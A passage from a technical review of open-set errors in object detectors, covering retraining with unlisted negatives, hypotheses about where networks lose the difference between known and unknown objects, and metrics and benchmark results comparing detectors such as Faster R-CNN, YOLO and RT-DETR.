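These counts include boxes on plain scenery, and some of the far images contain no recognisable object, so some boxes are not strictly open-set errors. The reductions are still very large for 2,000 images, although they were smaller, between 39% and 70%, for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. The test categories were new to the detectors, so memorising the added categories cannot explain the result. The class list and network design also stayed the same. This is good evidence that a lack of suitable negatives causes a large part of the error.

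For the Faster R-CNN result, Wu and colleagues froze the layers that compute the image features and trained only the proposal network and the second stage. The frozen features must therefore have contained much of the information needed to reject the unknown objects. This detector also uses the background veto, and the published counts do not separate the veto's effect from that of the extra training.

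YOLOv10's mAP fell by about one percentage point, from about 26%, which is close to the drop the veto alone caused in Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues say Faster R-CNN maintained its accuracy during the extra training, but they tabulate no final mAP for it or for RT-DETR.

A small loss of mAP does not by itself rule out the possibility that the detector only lowered all its scores. mAP depends on the order of the scores, so lowering them all in proportion would leave it unchanged while reducing the number of boxes above 0.25. YOLOv10's recall on small and heavily hidden known objects stayed about the same, which counts against this explanation. Comparing the error counts at equal recall on all known objects would be a cleaner test.

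#### A few pictures of horses

A detector trained on BDD100K often labels horses as pedestrians. Wu and colleagues therefore added between 0 and 256 horse images to its training data as background, then tested it on 1,500 other horse images. False detections fell by more than 60% with 64 added images and by more than 80% with 200, after which more images helped little. Most of the false detections were labeled "pedestrian", and these also fell the most. In a related test, about 100 images of monkeys or cattle reduced false detections on that animal by more than 70%.

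The horse experiment shows how little effort a developer needs to correct a mistake that has already been found. It is weaker evidence about objects that nobody anticipated, because after this training horses are no longer new to the detector and have become what this report earlier called known unknowns.

#### How close should the negatives be?

Wu and colleagues also varied how closely the added categories resembled the known classes. They measured this by comparing the category names with CLIP, a model that converts text and images into comparable lists of numbers. This version of the test used 500 added images and the 2,000 original training images on which the detector had made the most mistakes. Its starting counts differ somewhat from those in the main test.

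| Added categories | mAP on known classes | Boxes on near unknowns | Boxes on far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 26.3% | 770 | 574 |
| Most similar names | 24.6% | 143 | 60 |
| Least similar names | 25.2% | 226 | 108 |

The closest categories removed the most errors but lowered mAP by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the most distant ones. A likely reason is that negatives close to a known class also lower the scores of its less typical members. Still, the most distant categories removed 71% of the boxes on near unknowns and 81% of those on far unknowns. When Wu and colleagues measured closeness by comparing pictures instead of names, close and distant categories left almost the same number of boxes on near unknowns, 233 and 239. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including complete, unlisted objects among the negatives, and choosing the categories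 carefully adds less.

Some errors remain even after the extra training and an added filter for unknown objects. A detector trained on PASCAL VOC still labelled a white tiger cub "cat" and an offshore drilling platform "boat". Training on more negatives like the tiger cub might remove the first error but make the detector miss some real cats. The second may need a different remedy, because Wu and colleagues suspect that the detector was responding partly to the sea around the platform. Their maps of which image regions influenced its decisions show a similar reliance on surroundings in other errors.

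## Where in the network is the difference between known and unknown objects lost?

A detector trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes can give a zebra almost the same "horse" score as a real horse, even though the zebra's stripes are present in the pixels. The detector computes this score through dozens of layers, each of which computes new features from the output of earlier ones. If an early layer discards the stripes, no later layer can recover them, and the detector needs different features. If only the last layers ignore the stripes, the detector still contains the information needed to reject the zebra. The most direct measurements so far suggest that the loss occurs in the later layers, although they probably overstate how much is lost there.

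### Why training may discard the difference

Stripes are of little use for distinguishing the 20 VOC classes, so training does little to make the network preserve information about them. Horses can be brown, grey, black or patched, so a detector that labels them all correctly has to ignore much of the variation in their coats. As a network gets better at recognising horses, it can therefore become less sensitive to the difference between a horse and a zebra.

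Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. They tried to separate the dogs from the known classes using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. This gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, call the extreme case feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different images to nearly the same features.

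But poor results from a distance measure don't prove that the features are missing. Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained a linear classifier on their features for both known and unknown images to tell the two apart. They attributed the errors of this "oracle" to missing features. The plain distance did much worse than the oracle. When they kept only the directions in feature space most useful for a given set of unknown images, the distance's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

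A distance adds up deviations in every direction, so if stripes affect 20 features out of 2,000, ordinary variation in the other 1,980 can easily hide their effect. A developer cannot choose the right directions in advance, because the directions that worked best for one set of unknown images made the distance worse on others.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that a classifier's scores separate unknown objects from known ones mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new features are present. Ignoring a constant, the weighted sum behind the raw score of class k is

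s_k = Σ w_kj f_j

where f_j is the strength of feature j in the image and w_kj is the weight of that feature for class k. A wrench has no mane, hooves or long head, so few terms in the sum for "horse" are large and the score stays low. A zebra has all three. The score contains no separate term for "something here is new", so an unknown object with enough familiar features passes.

Several measurements fit this account. In a classifier trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of the known classes activated about 10 features above a fixed level, while images of the other four classes activated only about 6.

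They then checked whether the missing features describe the object or its surroundings. They trained a classifier on eight VOC classes, including dog, bird and train, and held out seven others, including cat, car and bus. To find the features that depend on the object, they blurred the object in copies of the known images and left everything else sharp. In the held-out image with the lowest top score, these features contributed 7.5 points less to the score than in an average known image. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of those points.

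The classifier rejected that image most clearly. The images at the other end of the range are more relevant to open-set errors, because the same familiar features contributed more to the unknown object's score than they do in an average picture of the known class. Over the whole test, the top raw score separated known from held-out objects with an AUROC of only 0.67, so many held-out objects scored as high as known ones.

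The hypothesis also predicts that a known object will look unknown when its familiar features are hidden. When Dietterich and Guyer compared blurred known objects with unblurred unknown ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The hypothesis further predicts that training on more classes should help, because it produces more specific features. In their CIFAR-100 test with 10 known and 10 unknown classes, adding 80 more training classes raised the AUROC of the top raw score from 0.757 to 0.886.

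Their remaining test is less conclusive. They expected the Mahalanobis distance to do badly because it uses all features, whether or not they matter to a class. It did, scoring 0.597 on CIFAR-10, against 0.883 for the top raw score. This could happen if the network had no features for new objects, but also if it had a few and the distance diluted them, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

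All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but a result from a detector is consistent with it. *NEST* (2026) tests a transformer-based detector with the 20 VOC classes. When the detector had outputs only for these classes, it gave a known-class label to 67.3% of the 15,704 unknown objects in the test. Another version had an additional output for "not known", and the median probability from this output was 0.84 for background but only 0.69 for unknown objects. If the output had responded to novelty, unknown objects should have scored at least as high as background. *NEST* suggests that they probably scored lower because an unknown object often resembles a known class, while background does not.

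The closer an unknown class is to a known one, the more confidently the network tends to confuse them, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* calls the "familiarity trap."

It is less clear whether the limitation is unavoidable. Dietterich and Guyer think it appears inherent in learning features from images without the new classes. They compare it with a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines later hardly responded to lines in the other direction. In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) tried to get around the limitation by measuring how much of the image the network's computation leaves unexplained and adding that to a familiarity score. They report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult tests. On CIFAR-100, where the unknown images resemble the known ones, AUROC rose only slightly, from 98.1% for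 the best earlier method to 98.5%.

### The attenuation hypothesis

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz et al., 2025) offers an explanation of why the scores depend so heavily on familiar features. A network may well have a feature that responds to stripes, perhaps because it helps to recognise tabby cats. The feature is useless for the class "horse", so training gives it a weight close to zero. In the weighted sum, this small weight weakens or nearly removes the evidence that a striped animal such as a zebra is not a horse.

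As an invented example, suppose the features for mane, hooves and stripes have strengths of 4, 3 and 6 in a zebra, and the weights for "horse" are 1, 0.8 and 0.02. The zebra's "horse" score is 4 + 2.4 + 0.12, or 6.52. A horse with the same mane and hooves but no stripes scores 6.4. The stripes are the zebra's strongest feature, but they barely change the score, and they raise it when they should lower it. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that an unusually strong feature can even raise the wrong class's score substantially, despite its small weight.

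Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the effect with one ImageNet class and a large transformer-based classifier. The average raw score was 8.96 for images of the class and 8.14 for the unknown images that the classifier most confidently assigned to it. These averages are close partly because the researchers picked the most confident errors. Their own score, COSTARR, compares the features and the weighted products with the class average, then multiplies the result by a rescaled raw score. It averaged 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones. This wider gap shows that the same images differ in ways that the raw score hardly reflects.

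A better test is to compare the features before and after weighting. Rabinowitz and colleagues did this with a measure that rewards correct labels on known images and penalises accepting unknown ones.

| Classifier | Weighted products only | Unweighted features only | Full COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

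The unknown images come from NINCO, a collection chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet. The difference is large for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. But the versions with only one kind of feature also use that kind to choose the class, so part of the gap may come from misclassifying known images. Weighting made almost no difference in the two newer networks. Attenuation is therefore a plausible mechanism, but its importance seems to vary greatly between networks, and Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test it on detectors.

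The hypothesis is compatible with Dietterich and Guyer's but more specific, since it attributes the loss of the difference between known and unknown objects to the weights of the last layer. Any of the detector's many earlier layers could already have removed that difference.

### Measuring the difference layer by layer

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) applied the same distance measure at successive layers of unchanged detectors. The main detector is a Faster R-CNN. Its backbone, which converts the image into a feature map, has four groups of layers. A feature pyramid then combines maps of different resolutions so that the detector can handle both small and large objects. The box head then processes each candidate region in two further layers and computes the class scores.

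The PLUM method has three steps. It first takes the part of the feature map inside a box, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid, and averages the cells. At the last backbone stage, this gives 2,048 numbers, which PLUM rescales into a vector z of length 1.

PLUM then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of z over the training detections labelled as class c, and Σ describes how the numbers in z vary and correlate around those averages. The calculation uses no unknown objects.

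In the last step, PLUM ranks the distance only among known-class boxes of similar size that also touch, or also do not touch, the edge of the image. (It first corrects for any remaining trend with box area.) With n such reference boxes, the rank is

u = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as far away) / (n + 1)

A box with a rank below 0.05 counts as unknown. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. Its rank was 0.002, so hardly any comparable known-class box lay as far from the class averages. A real horse had a rank of 0.92.

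The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages. The last two rows are for Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, whose decoder turns the learned queries into boxes and classes.

| Layer | VOC, without ranking | VOC, with ranking | BDD100K, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 1 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| Backbone, stage 2 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
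| Backbone, stage 3 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 94.9 |
| Backbone, last stage | 74.2 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | not measured |
| Box head, first layer | 54.7 | 60.2 | 88.2 |
| Box head, second layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 86.6 |
| Class scores | 78.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| Deformable DETR, backbone | 80.4 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| Deformable DETR, decoder | 57.6 | 48.8 | 87.6 |

With ranking, the separation between known and unknown objects on VOC improves through the backbone, drops by about 11 points in the feature pyramid, and drops by another 22 in the first layer of the box head. In Deformable DETR, it falls from 92.9 to chance. Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern to the layers after the backbone serving only to find and classify known objects, so training does not lead them to preserve other information.

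The backbone may already have been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, as detector backbones usually are, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes include zebras. Some of the separation at the last backbone stage may therefore come from that earlier training. If so, a backbone trained only on VOC might preserve less.

On BDD100K the separation falls much less, to between 84 and 88 in the later layers of both detectors. One likely reason is that the ten driving classes are mostly vehicles and traffic equipment, while the test photographs contain many animals and household objects. A network can still separate a pizza from a truck even if it has discarded finer differences, such as that between a zebra and a horse.

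These results qualify both the familiarity and attenuation hypotheses. Dietterich and Guyer measured distances only at the last feature layer, and the corresponding layer of Faster R-CNN, the second in the box head, also does badly here. Unknown objects do produce unusual features in the backbone, but we cannot tell from the distance whether they are unusual because something new is present or because something familiar is missing, so the familiarity hypothesis may still hold there. Attenuation by the class-score weights cannot have caused the largest drop, which comes well before the last layer, but similar suppression in earlier layers might have.

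### How box size hides the difference

Ranking boxes within their size group alone raises the last backbone stage's AUROC on VOC from 74.2 to 91.8, and adding border contact and the correction for area brings it to 93.0. The class scores have an AUROC of 78.0, so without the ranking step the backbone would appear to contain less of the difference between known and unknown objects than the final output.

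Known objects lie much farther from the class averages in some box sizes than in others. In an artificial example by Lee and colleagues, known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with the same spread, and unknown objects lie 2 farther out in each. On a single scale for all boxes, an unknown object in a large box, at about 2, looks far more normal than a known object in a small box, at about 10. The AUROC is 71 on that scale and rises to 92 when objects are compared only with others in boxes of similar size, with the distances unchanged.

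About 84% of the known-unknown pairs in the VOC test involve boxes that differ in size group or border contact, so this effect could be large. In one pair of examples, a single threshold accepted large boxes on zebras and on a pizza, while PLUM flagged them as unknown. However, ranking helps the later layers only a little. It raises the score of the box head's second layer only from 58.5 to 65.0, so box size explains little of what that layer does to the difference between known and unknown objects.

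### What a distance can miss

The table shows that the distance misses information. The detector computes its class scores entirely from the second layer of the box head, so that layer must contain at least as much information as the scores. Yet the distance reaches 65.0 at that layer and 76.9 at the class scores. The extra separation must have been present in the second layer in a form that the distance does not capture. The fall from 93.0 to 65.0 therefore combines real loss with dilution, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

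Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a trained probe, a small classifier fitted to a layer's features, might still detect the difference in the later layers. *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in PROB, a transformer-based detector with an output for unknown objects. A linear probe on the decoder's 256 features separated unknown objects from empty background with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.642 for the detector's own objectness score. However, this is a different task from separating zebras from horses. A simple similarity search on the decoder features also worked markedly worse than one on features from a separate image model.

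Wu and colleagues froze the feature pyramid, along with other layers, when they retrained Faster R-CNN to treat unlisted objects as background. The pyramid's output can therefore be used to reject many unknown objects, even though a distance measure separates known from unknown objects less well there than in the backbone.

A high AUROC can also be misleading, because the known and unknown objects come from different photograph collections. Lee and colleagues tested for this by placing boxes of the same sizes where the detector had found nothing. A score that responds only to objects should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 50, on such boxes. PLUM reached 73.5 for the VOC detector and OpenImages, so it partly responds to the collection or its typical scenery. In the other three pairings it stayed within 6 points of chance.

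The COCO results are therefore safer to rely on, and they show the same pattern: 91.5 at the last backbone stage, 82.4 in the pyramid, 60.7 and 64.8 in the box head, and 77.1 at the class scores. When Lee and colleagues also took the known objects from COCO photographs, the AUROC of PLUM changed by 0.6 points. Earlier evidence for the backbone largely fails this check. Wilson and colleagues trained a small network on backbone features to tell normal training images from slightly altered copies, and it separated known from unknown objects very well on the usual benchmark. Its AUROC fell by 28.4 points when Lee and colleagues ran the same check on it.

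Even at the best layer, this method cannot distinguish some unknown objects from known ones. When PLUM accepts 95% of known detections on VOC, it also accepts 36.7% of unknown ones. In one failure that Lee and colleagues show, PLUM accepts a zebra that closely resembles a horse, with or without the ranking step. PLUM had the highest AUROC of the compared scores that use no outside model, but the unknown objects most similar to known classes may already differ too little from them in the backbone for a distance to separate them.

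### Context as another route to the error

Some open-set errors may have little to do with how the network represents the object. Wu and colleagues examined wrong "bird" detections by a YOLOv10 trained on VOC, using saliency maps, which colour parts of an image by how strongly they activate the network. They averaged the features inside each detected box across every level of the feature pyramid to produce a single map. The maps mostly highlight the object's body, and sometimes its immediate surroundings, when the detection is correct, but they highlight green foliage for many of the wrong "bird" detections.

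Wu and colleagues suggest that the detector has learned to predict a class from either the object's features or its usual context. Birds in the training photographs often sit in trees, so leaves alone may raise the "bird" score. If so, preserving more detail about the unknown object might not prevent the error, because the leaves would still raise that score. Some of the boxes may also be false detections on scenery rather than open-set errors.

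After the extra training on unlisted objects, the maps for known objects concentrate more on the objects themselves. This fits the explanation, since the added photographs could have trained the detector not to rely on context alone.

The maps are suggestive but do not establish a cause, because they show where the averaged features are strong, not which of those features raised the score for "bird". A leaf could activate many features that have almost no weight for that class. Wu and colleagues also present selected examples and do not count how many errors follow the pattern. A causal test would change the foliage and leave the object as it is, the reverse of the blurring experiment by Dietterich and Guyer. If the "bird" score dropped when a plain grey surface replaced the leaves, the leaves would have contributed to the error.

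## How often does the error happen, and with which objects?

In a 2025 test on photographs that Montoya and colleagues checked by hand, detectors trained on PASCAL VOC labeled 24% to 50% of the unknown objects as known classes in images of things similar to those classes, such as zebras and laptops. In images of less similar things, they mislabeled 8% to 23%. Both ranges depend on the confidence threshold and the choice of photographs. Other studies report very different figures, often because they count errors differently.

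### Three ways to count

The absolute open-set error (AOSE) is the number of unknown objects that a detector reports as a known class. The 18,331 errors that Miller and colleagues found in computer-rendered rooms are a count of this kind. Such a count is hard to interpret without knowing how many unknown objects the test contained. Montoya and colleagues therefore introduced the normalised open-set error (nOSE):

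nOSE = AOSE / number of labelled unknown objects

A third measure, wilderness impact (WI), comes from Dhamija and colleagues and describes how much the errors lower a detector's precision:

WI = (precision without unknown objects / precision with unknown objects) − 1

Suppose a detector makes 800 correct detections and 200 ordinary false ones, so its precision is 0.80. It then runs on additional images containing 400 labelled unknown objects and assigns a known class to 100 of them. Its overall precision falls to 800 / 1,100, or 0.727, and WI is 0.80 / 0.727 − 1, or 0.10. The AOSE is 100 and the nOSE is 25%.

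The 800 correct detections cancel out of the WI formula, leaving the number of open-set errors divided by the number of all other detections, here 100 / 1,000. This simpler form shows how WI changes with the test or the detector.

| Measure | Original example | Twice as many unknown objects | Twice as many ordinary false detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOSE | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| nOSE | 25% | 25% | 25% |
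| WI | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.083 |

Only nOSE stays the same when the test contains more unknown objects. As the last column shows, a detector that makes more ordinary mistakes gets a lower (better) WI, even though it handles unknown objects the same way.

A detector that ignores every unknown object scores zero on all three measures. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* raises this as a drawback of WI, because the paper aims to find and flag unknown objects. Zero is the right target for a closed-set detector, but a score of zero doesn't show whether someone needed to know the object was there.

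The measured error rate also depends on the counting rules. Montoya and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.5 between the box and the unknown object, so an elephant counts as ignored if the detector draws a "cow" box around only its head. If the detector draws two boxes that meet this threshold around the same elephant, one labeled "cow" and the other "horse", there are two errors when counting boxes but only one when counting objects. Unknown objects without ground-truth labels are not counted.

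### Early results

Dhamija and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC and tested them on VOC photographs mixed with a growing number of COCO photographs. They called the ratio of images with unknown objects to images with known ones the wilderness ratio. According to *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*, detectors with a background class, such as Faster R-CNN, handled unknown objects better than RetinaNet and the early YOLO detectors. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, 2021) notes that the detectors labelled unknown objects as known classes even though they had been trained to ignore some unlabelled objects.

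A later comparison shows how much this ranking depends on the measure. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* tested Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on about 5,000 VOC images and 5,000 COCO images containing 20 unknown classes.

| Detector | mAP on known classes | AOSE | WI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.5% | 15,118 | 0.184 |
| RetinaNet | 57.4% | 38,071 | 0.146 |

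RetinaNet made two and a half times as many errors but had a lower WI, probably because the two metrics cover different ranges of confidence scores. AOSE covers every detection above the threshold, which was only 0.05 for Faster R-CNN, while WI covers only detections above the score at which the detector finds 80% of the known objects. RetinaNet evidently gave many unknown objects a known class with a low score, and somewhat fewer with a high one. A user with a strict threshold would see few of those 38,071 errors.

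Raising the threshold for Faster R-CNN from 0.05 to 0.1 removed 21% of its errors. WI barely changed, because its cut-off depends on recall, not the threshold. The higher threshold also removed some correct detections of known objects, and mAP fell by half a percentage point.

#### The effect of the mix

The same study added different numbers of COCO photographs to the VOC test set. These photographs contained no objects from VOC classes, so the set of known objects stayed the same.

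| COCO images added | AOSE | Errors per added image | WI | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 80.1% |
| 2,500 | 6,015 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 78.0% |
| 5,000 | 12,409 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 74.5% |
| 20,000 | 48,618 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 63.9% |

Faster R-CNN made about 2.4 errors per added image throughout. Its WI more than tripled and its mAP fell by 16 points only because the test contained more unfamiliar photographs. (These mAP figures are not comparable with the 48.7% that Montoya and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN on VOC, probably because they used stricter overlap requirements.)

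A test set with four photographs of unfamiliar objects for every one of familiar objects is an extreme mix. Wu and colleagues estimated how common unknown objects are in ordinary test images by running a second detector that recognises more than 500 classes. In 10,000 BDD100K driving scenes, it found 185,945 objects in the ten known classes and 8,129 outside them, so about one object in 24 was unknown. In the VOC test images, the share was about one in 18. These estimates are low because the second detector is also limited to a fixed list of classes.

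If a detector mislabelled a quarter of the unknown objects in those driving scenes, it would add about 2,000 errors to a test with 186,000 known objects. Those errors would lower precision by only about one percentage point, which ordinary testing could easily miss. The same detector would do far worse where most objects were unfamiliar.

#### The effect of the class

The kind of unknown object also matters. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* also increased the number of unknown classes in steps of 20, adding 5,000 COCO images at each step. With the first group, which included outdoor objects, accessories, appliances and trucks, Faster R-CNN averaged 3.0 errors per COCO image. The average fell to 2.3 when sports equipment and food were added, and to 1.7 when electronics, kitchen items, furniture and other indoor objects were added as well.

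One possible reason is that the detector has learned to ignore household objects, because many appear unlabelled in VOC photographs. The test cannot confirm this, because the number of unknown objects per photograph may also have changed between steps.

### Near, far and farther unknowns

*FindMeIfYouCan*, a 2025 benchmark by Montoya and colleagues, tests the effect of similarity more directly. They started from the image sets of Du and colleagues, used a program to remove images with labelled known objects, and checked the rest by hand for known objects that had not been labelled. In the original sets, 106 images contained people or parts of people and 142 contained dining tables.

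Such mistakes had inflated earlier error counts. Wu and colleagues used their second detector to check the original OpenImages set and found known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images. These objects accounted for 12.75% of the VOC detector's detections in that set.

For detectors trained on VOC, Montoya and colleagues divided the cleaned images into near and far sets. They drew up a list of categories that resemble a VOC class in meaning or appearance:

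| Known class | Near unknowns |
|---|---|
| Horse | Zebra |
| Cat | Jaguar, leopard, cheetah |
| Dog | Bear, fox |
| Television | Laptop, tablet computer |
| Sofa | Bed |
| Chair | Bench |
| Potted plant | Vase |
| Dining table | Fork, spoon, cup, bowl, apple, orange, carrot and others |

Images with any of these categories went into the near set, along with images of raccoons, otters, hedgehogs, seals and sea lions. All others went into the far set. The team then added more photographs from COCO and OpenImages and checked each one by hand.

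Some entries in the near set are debatable. A carrot, for example, often lies on a dining table but looks nothing like one. The set therefore mixes look-alikes with objects that merely appear in the same scenes, so its average error rate may be lower than the rate for zebras or leopards alone.

The images used to test detectors trained on BDD100K form a third group, called farther. Using CLIP, Montoya and colleagues found that these everyday scenes were less similar to BDD100K's driving scenes than the far set was to VOC. They removed images with people, because pedestrians are a known class, and kept the rest as one group. The comparison between far and farther unknowns is weaker than the one between near and far, because the detector, its training images and its class list change along with the similarity.

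The six sets contain 7,767 images in total. The four detectors run on them were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8, RT-DETR, and a version of Faster R-CNN that Du and colleagues trained with artificial outliers, using a method called VOS. Each detector used the confidence threshold that gave it the highest mAP on known classes.

#### Error rates by detector

The published nOSE values are for detectors combined with a filter that can change a label to "unknown". For each detector and image set, the table below gives the highest value, which came from the filter that changed the fewest labels. With RT-DETR, this filter caught essentially none of the unknown objects, so the values are RT-DETR's error rates without a filter. With the other detectors, it caught at most 3% of the unknown objects, so their error rates without a filter may be up to three percentage points higher.

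| Detector | Near, COCO | Near, OpenImages | Far, COCO | Far, OpenImages | Farther, COCO | Farther, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 44.6% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | 50.0% | 37.3% | 22.6% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 43.6% | 34.3% | 23.2% | 15.9% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| RT-DETR | 23.8% | 31.7% | 7.5% | 16.4% | 28.6% | 20.6% |

All four detectors had a much higher error rate on near unknowns than on far ones. Montoya and colleagues describe this as two findings, that detectors locate near unknowns more often and that they mistake them for known classes more often. Without a filter, the two rates are the same, because a closed-set detector labels every unknown object it locates as a known class.

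Faster R-CNN missed about 55% of the labelled objects in the near COCO set, 79% in the far set and 95% in the farther set. This fits the earlier evidence that objectness generalizes best to unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes.

The detector drew no box at all on many photographs. Before the clean-up, Faster R-CNN trained on VOC reported nothing in 36% of the COCO images and 27% of the OpenImages ones. When it was trained on BDD100K, those figures were 45% and the 59% mentioned earlier. It is reasonable for a detector trained to find cars and traffic lights to report nothing in a picture of a pizza, but it would be less reasonable if the picture showed an animal standing on a road.

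Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between near and far unknowns in images from more than 500 OpenImages categories. A YOLOv10 trained on VOC produced 946 boxes on 1,000 near images and 440 on 1,000 far ones. The drop is similar to that in *FindMeIfYouCan*, where YOLOv8's error rate roughly halved from the near set to the far set.

RT-DETR is an exception to the downward trend. When trained on driving scenes, it labeled 28.6% of the farther COCO unknowns as known classes, a higher rate than for the near COCO unknowns. Montoya and colleagues base their main conclusion on the average across detectors, which does not show this result.

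Part of the reason may be that the threshold that gives the best mAP on BDD100K is low enough to let many doubtful detections through. RT-DETR also seems to have drawn many stray boxes. In the OpenImages set, only about one in eight boxes that the better filters flagged as unknown matched a labelled unknown object. Whatever the cause, low similarity to the known classes does not guarantee a low error rate.

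### Do some architectures make more errors?

Wu and colleagues ran three unmodified detectors, all trained on PASCAL VOC, on their 1,000 near images with a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | Boxes reported | Boxes per image |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 946 | 0.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,150 | 2.2 |
| RT-DETR | 2,311 | 2.3 |

RT-DETR reported more than twice as many boxes as YOLOv10. The order was the same for the BDD100K versions in the retraining experiment described earlier. The numbers don't support the conclusion that YOLO detectors are safer around unknown objects.

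These figures are counts of boxes, not error rates per object, and like the counts in that experiment, they include boxes on plain scenery. An average of 2.3 boxes per image could mean that RT-DETR mislabels most of the objects in a typical photograph, or that it draws several boxes on a few of them.

The shared threshold is the larger problem. A confidence of 0.25 does not mean the same thing in each detector, because the detectors compute scores differently and are trained with different losses. At 0.25, one detector might find 80% of the known objects and another 65%, and the first would probably make more errors on unknown objects because it reports more detections overall. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold so that they all find the same share of known objects.

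*FindMeIfYouCan* chose a separate threshold for each detector and found that RT-DETR had the lowest error rate on near unknowns from COCO, about half that of Faster R-CNN. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found slightly more boxes from RT-DETR than from Faster R-CNN. The two studies also used different photographs and separately trained networks, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Together, the results give little reason to prefer one family of detectors for its handling of unknown objects.

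The detectors in both comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. *NEST*, the 2026 test mentioned above, reports a per-object error rate of 67.3%. This is higher than any rate in *FindMeIfYouCan*, although a lower threshold or a different choice of objects could explain the gap. The *NEST* result gives no sign that newer designs have removed the problem.

### Does better accuracy on known classes bring fewer errors?

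Research on image classifiers had suggested that a detector that recognises horses more reliably might also make fewer mistakes about zebras, and *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* used a longer training schedule for this reason.

Detectors with higher mAP do not always make fewer of these errors. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, RT-DETR had by far the highest mAP on VOC, and it made far fewer errors than Faster R-CNN on the COCO images. On OpenImages, its error rate was only about three points lower than Faster R-CNN's for near unknowns, and it was higher for far unknowns. On BDD100K, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR had nearly the same mAP (31.2%, 32.2% and 33.3%), but RT-DETR's error rate was four to seven times that of the other two.

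Detectors with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in how often they make this error, as Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet do in AOSE. Training Faster R-CNN with VOS left its mAP on VOC almost unchanged, at 48.9%, but raised the error rate on near COCO unknowns from 44.6% to 50.0%. VOS is meant to make a filter work better, so this increase doesn't mean the method failed, but users who leave out the filter gain nothing from it.

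In 2021, Lau and colleagues released Natural Adversarial Objects, a test set of unaltered photographs on which detectors make confident mistakes. HyperAI's leaderboard for the test set, *Object Detection On Nao*, lists the mAP of seven detectors with and without the out-of-distribution objects.

| Detector | mAP without unknown objects | mAP with unknown objects | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
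| EfficientDet-D4 | 29.6% | 15.0% | 49% |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 26.6% | 13.6% | 49% |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 25.4% | 12.8% | 50% |
| Mask R-CNN | 24.6% | 15.2% | 38% |
| Faster R-CNN | 22.8% | 13.5% | 41% |
| RetinaNet | 19.5% | 11.1% | 43% |
| YOLOv3 | 17.5% | 10.0% | 43% |

The three EfficientDet models were the most accurate without unknown objects, but they lost the largest share of their mAP when unknown objects were added. Mask R-CNN moved from fourth place to first. This is weak evidence that accurate detectors are more vulnerable, because a test set built from known mistakes is usually hardest on the detectors that made them. Because the examples were selected this way, the losses also do not show how often errors occur in ordinary photographs.

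Accuracy on known classes probably has no fixed relation to open-set errors because a detector can improve its mAP in different ways. If it learns finer distinctions between horses and cows, it may also become better at rejecting zebras. If it learns to detect small, distant or half-hidden horses, it has to accept weaker evidence for "horse" and may label more zebras as horses.

When Wu and colleagues retrained YOLOv10, they removed most of its false boxes while barely lowering its mAP. This experiment shows most clearly that the false-box count and mAP can change separately. A developer who compared the two versions by mAP alone would have chosen the original, which made five to eight times as many of these mistakes.

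## How does it differ from a classifier's failure on an unfamiliar image?

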